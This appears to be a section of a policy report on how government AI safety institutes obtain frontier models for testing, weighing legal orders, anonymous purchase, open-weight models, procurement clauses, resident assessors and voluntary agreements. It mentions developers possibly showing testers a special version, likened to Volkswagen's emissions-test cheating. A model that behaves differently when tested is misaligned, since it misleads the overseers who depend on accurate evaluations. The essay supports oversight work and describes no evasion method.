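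Britain has a smaller market, so the same threat would put less pressure on developers. A developer that disliked a British testing law could launch its product everywhere else first. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A British court could order those local businesses to hand over whatever they control, though that might not include a model on a server in the United States.

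British and European laws cannot override US government restrictions. If the US government forbids a company to export a model and a British law requires the company to supply it to AISI, the company has to break one of the two laws. An American company would almost certainly break the British one, because its executives, servers and most of its money are within reach of American courts. A British law would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House request of September 2026, but probably not a strong enough reason to refuse it.

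An American law would remove the territorial problem only for the US government. AISI would still have to ask for access. If release depended on federal approval, developers might hesitate to show a model to foreign testers before getting that approval.

### What a legal order can't obtain

An institute that receives a model's weights under a court order still needs suitable software, enough computers and a good scaffold to make the model work well. The developer's staff know which tools and instructions suit the model from months of using it. If the developer doesn't cooperate, testers might have to work this out for themselves with every new model, as AISI did in its two weeks of scaffolding work.

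The European regulation requires providers to make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. But the Commission would find it hard to prove that an engineer who gave correct but unhelpful answers was impeding it.

A legal order also works best for things that testers know about. The Commission could demand a list of known weaknesses like the one Anthropic shared in 2025, and employee-level access might let its staff search for such a list. It could not easily demand an engineer's unwritten hunch that a certain kind of attack might work.

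The European Commission has its own experts to reduce this dependence. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent members, most of whom work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission can also hire outside evaluators, but it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluators' independence but counts against some of the people who know the models best.

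### Testing without permission

An institute that buys access after release can do so anonymously. The developer then can't prepare a special version for the institute, as it could when inviting the institute to test. In 2014, engineers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than the cars emitted in official tests. Volkswagen later admitted that its software could recognise the official test. Anonymous purchases could reveal a similar difference between the model that a developer shows to governments and the one it sells.

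Buying access removes the need for the developer's consent, but the tester still faces the same safeguards as the public, and the developer can close the tester's account unless a law forbids it. Institutes also cannot buy a model that the developer sells only to selected partners.

Open-weight models give testers deeper access than public products do. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo its effect. Testers can't easily run such an experiment on a model they can only send questions to.

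The main weakness of testing open models instead of closed ones is that open models lag behind at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrower gap makes open models a better substitute for closed ones, at least for hacking, but it also gives governments less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

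If a closed model goes on sale on 1 June and the current gap between closed and open models holds, open models will match its hacking ability between October and the start of January. An institute with eight days of early access would learn about that ability in late May, and one that has to wait for the launch would learn about it in June. The second institute loses only a week or two of several months' warning, provided that the public version reveals the ability. Its greater losses are in the depth of its testing and the chance to get safeguards repaired before customers use the model.

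### Procurement, allies and resident assessors

Governments that buy AI systems could write access for testers into their contracts. A court could enforce such a clause, so a developer that accepted the contract could no longer withdraw access at will. But the contract would most naturally cover the product the government is buying, and the developer could refuse to include its next model. The clause also wouldn't affect companies that don't want government business. And a government that relies on a developer's product is more reluctant to cancel the contract over a missed test.

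Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set testing requirements for AI used in critical national infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service could certify domestic firms to do the tests. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate with those firms, but only if they wanted their models used in that infrastructure.

Allied institutes can save each other work. AISI's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart covered running joint tests and sharing research and access to models. In 2026 AISI added a partnership with Australia's institute on evaluation methods and research findings, and a joint statement with Germany. But such agreements don't create a new source of models, and the 2024 agreement didn't prevent the White House from asking developers in 2026 to keep models from AISI. A group of countries could have more influence if they made access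 for one institute a condition of selling in any of their markets, but that would again require laws.

Resident assessors, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, avoid two other limits of ordinary testing, the short window before launch and the narrow view that a finished model provides. But they stay only as long as the company wants them, and governments learn only what the assessors are allowed to pass on. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, calls independent monitors one of the most promising ideas. He argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that legislation must require them at every company.

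### The case for voluntary access

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak argued that governments couldn't write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Developments over the next two years lent his argument some support. A law drafted in 2023 might well have required access to a finished chatbot. By 2025 the institutes were using classifier scores and the written reasoning of monitoring models, which few legislators would have thought to list. Developers could supply these as soon as the testers wanted them.

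Voluntary arrangements are also quick to make. In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards, which did not require an act of Parliament. The EU's enforcement powers over these models took effect more than five years after the first draft of the AI Act.

The strongest argument against legal powers is that they would make companies less candid. An engineer who tells a friendly tester about a weakness gets free help repairing it. If the same tester can recommend a fine of 3% of global turnover, the company's lawyers will want to read every document first, and they will see a list of known weaknesses as an admission of fault. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while the Commission was still reading answers to its questions about two months after sending them. The comparison is somewhat unfair,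 because the Commission was investigating past incidents rather than helping to fix a product, but it shows how differently the two relationships work.

### The case against it

Opponents of voluntary access can point to three failures. A developer can leave at any time and for any reason, as Anthropic did for one model in September 2026. Coverage is uneven, since the companies that most need an outside check may never ask for it. And when a developer breaks its word, a government can only complain or threaten it with something unrelated to testing.

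The European case also weakens the argument about candour, because the AI Office wasn't satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their own mistakes.

Some industries combine compulsory rules with candid reporting. American pilots, for instance, can report many of their unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator then generally waives the penalty. An AI law could give similar protection to a developer that reports a weakness before the testers find it.

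A law would also help the developers that already cooperate, because their rivals would face the same delays and costs. This may be one reason a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

Legal requirements and voluntary agreements can coexist. A law could require developers to supply each major new model by a certain date, with safeguards off, and leave any further access to agreement. Companies might then provide only the legal minimum. That could make tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models shallower, because both companies have often given more than such a law would require. Any minimum would still improve access to models from developers that have given governments nothing.

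### Should AISI rely less on early access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI make itself less vulnerable by doing more work that doesn't need unreleased models. They want it to support Britain's testing industry, starting with AISI's Inspect software, and to research neglected problems, such as how to verify developers' claims and trace the actions of AI agents. They think Britain could act as an honest broker on such subjects because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. Moving away from pre-release tests would free some staff, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading AISI's specialists too thinly.

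The proposal would make a refusal less damaging to the institute, but not to the public, who would still have no independent test of that model before its launch. The proposal could also be hard to reverse. AISI can test a model in three working days because it keeps its tests up to date and has engineers who know the developers' systems. If it let those skills lapse, it would struggle to use any legal right to access that Parliament might later grant.

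Research on verification is the most promising part of the plan because it could reduce the dependence. A reliable way to check that a released model matches the tested one, or to run deep tests without exposing the weights, would remove some of developers' best reasons for refusing access. This research will take time, and AISI would probably need at least one developer's cooperation to test the methods on a real frontier model.
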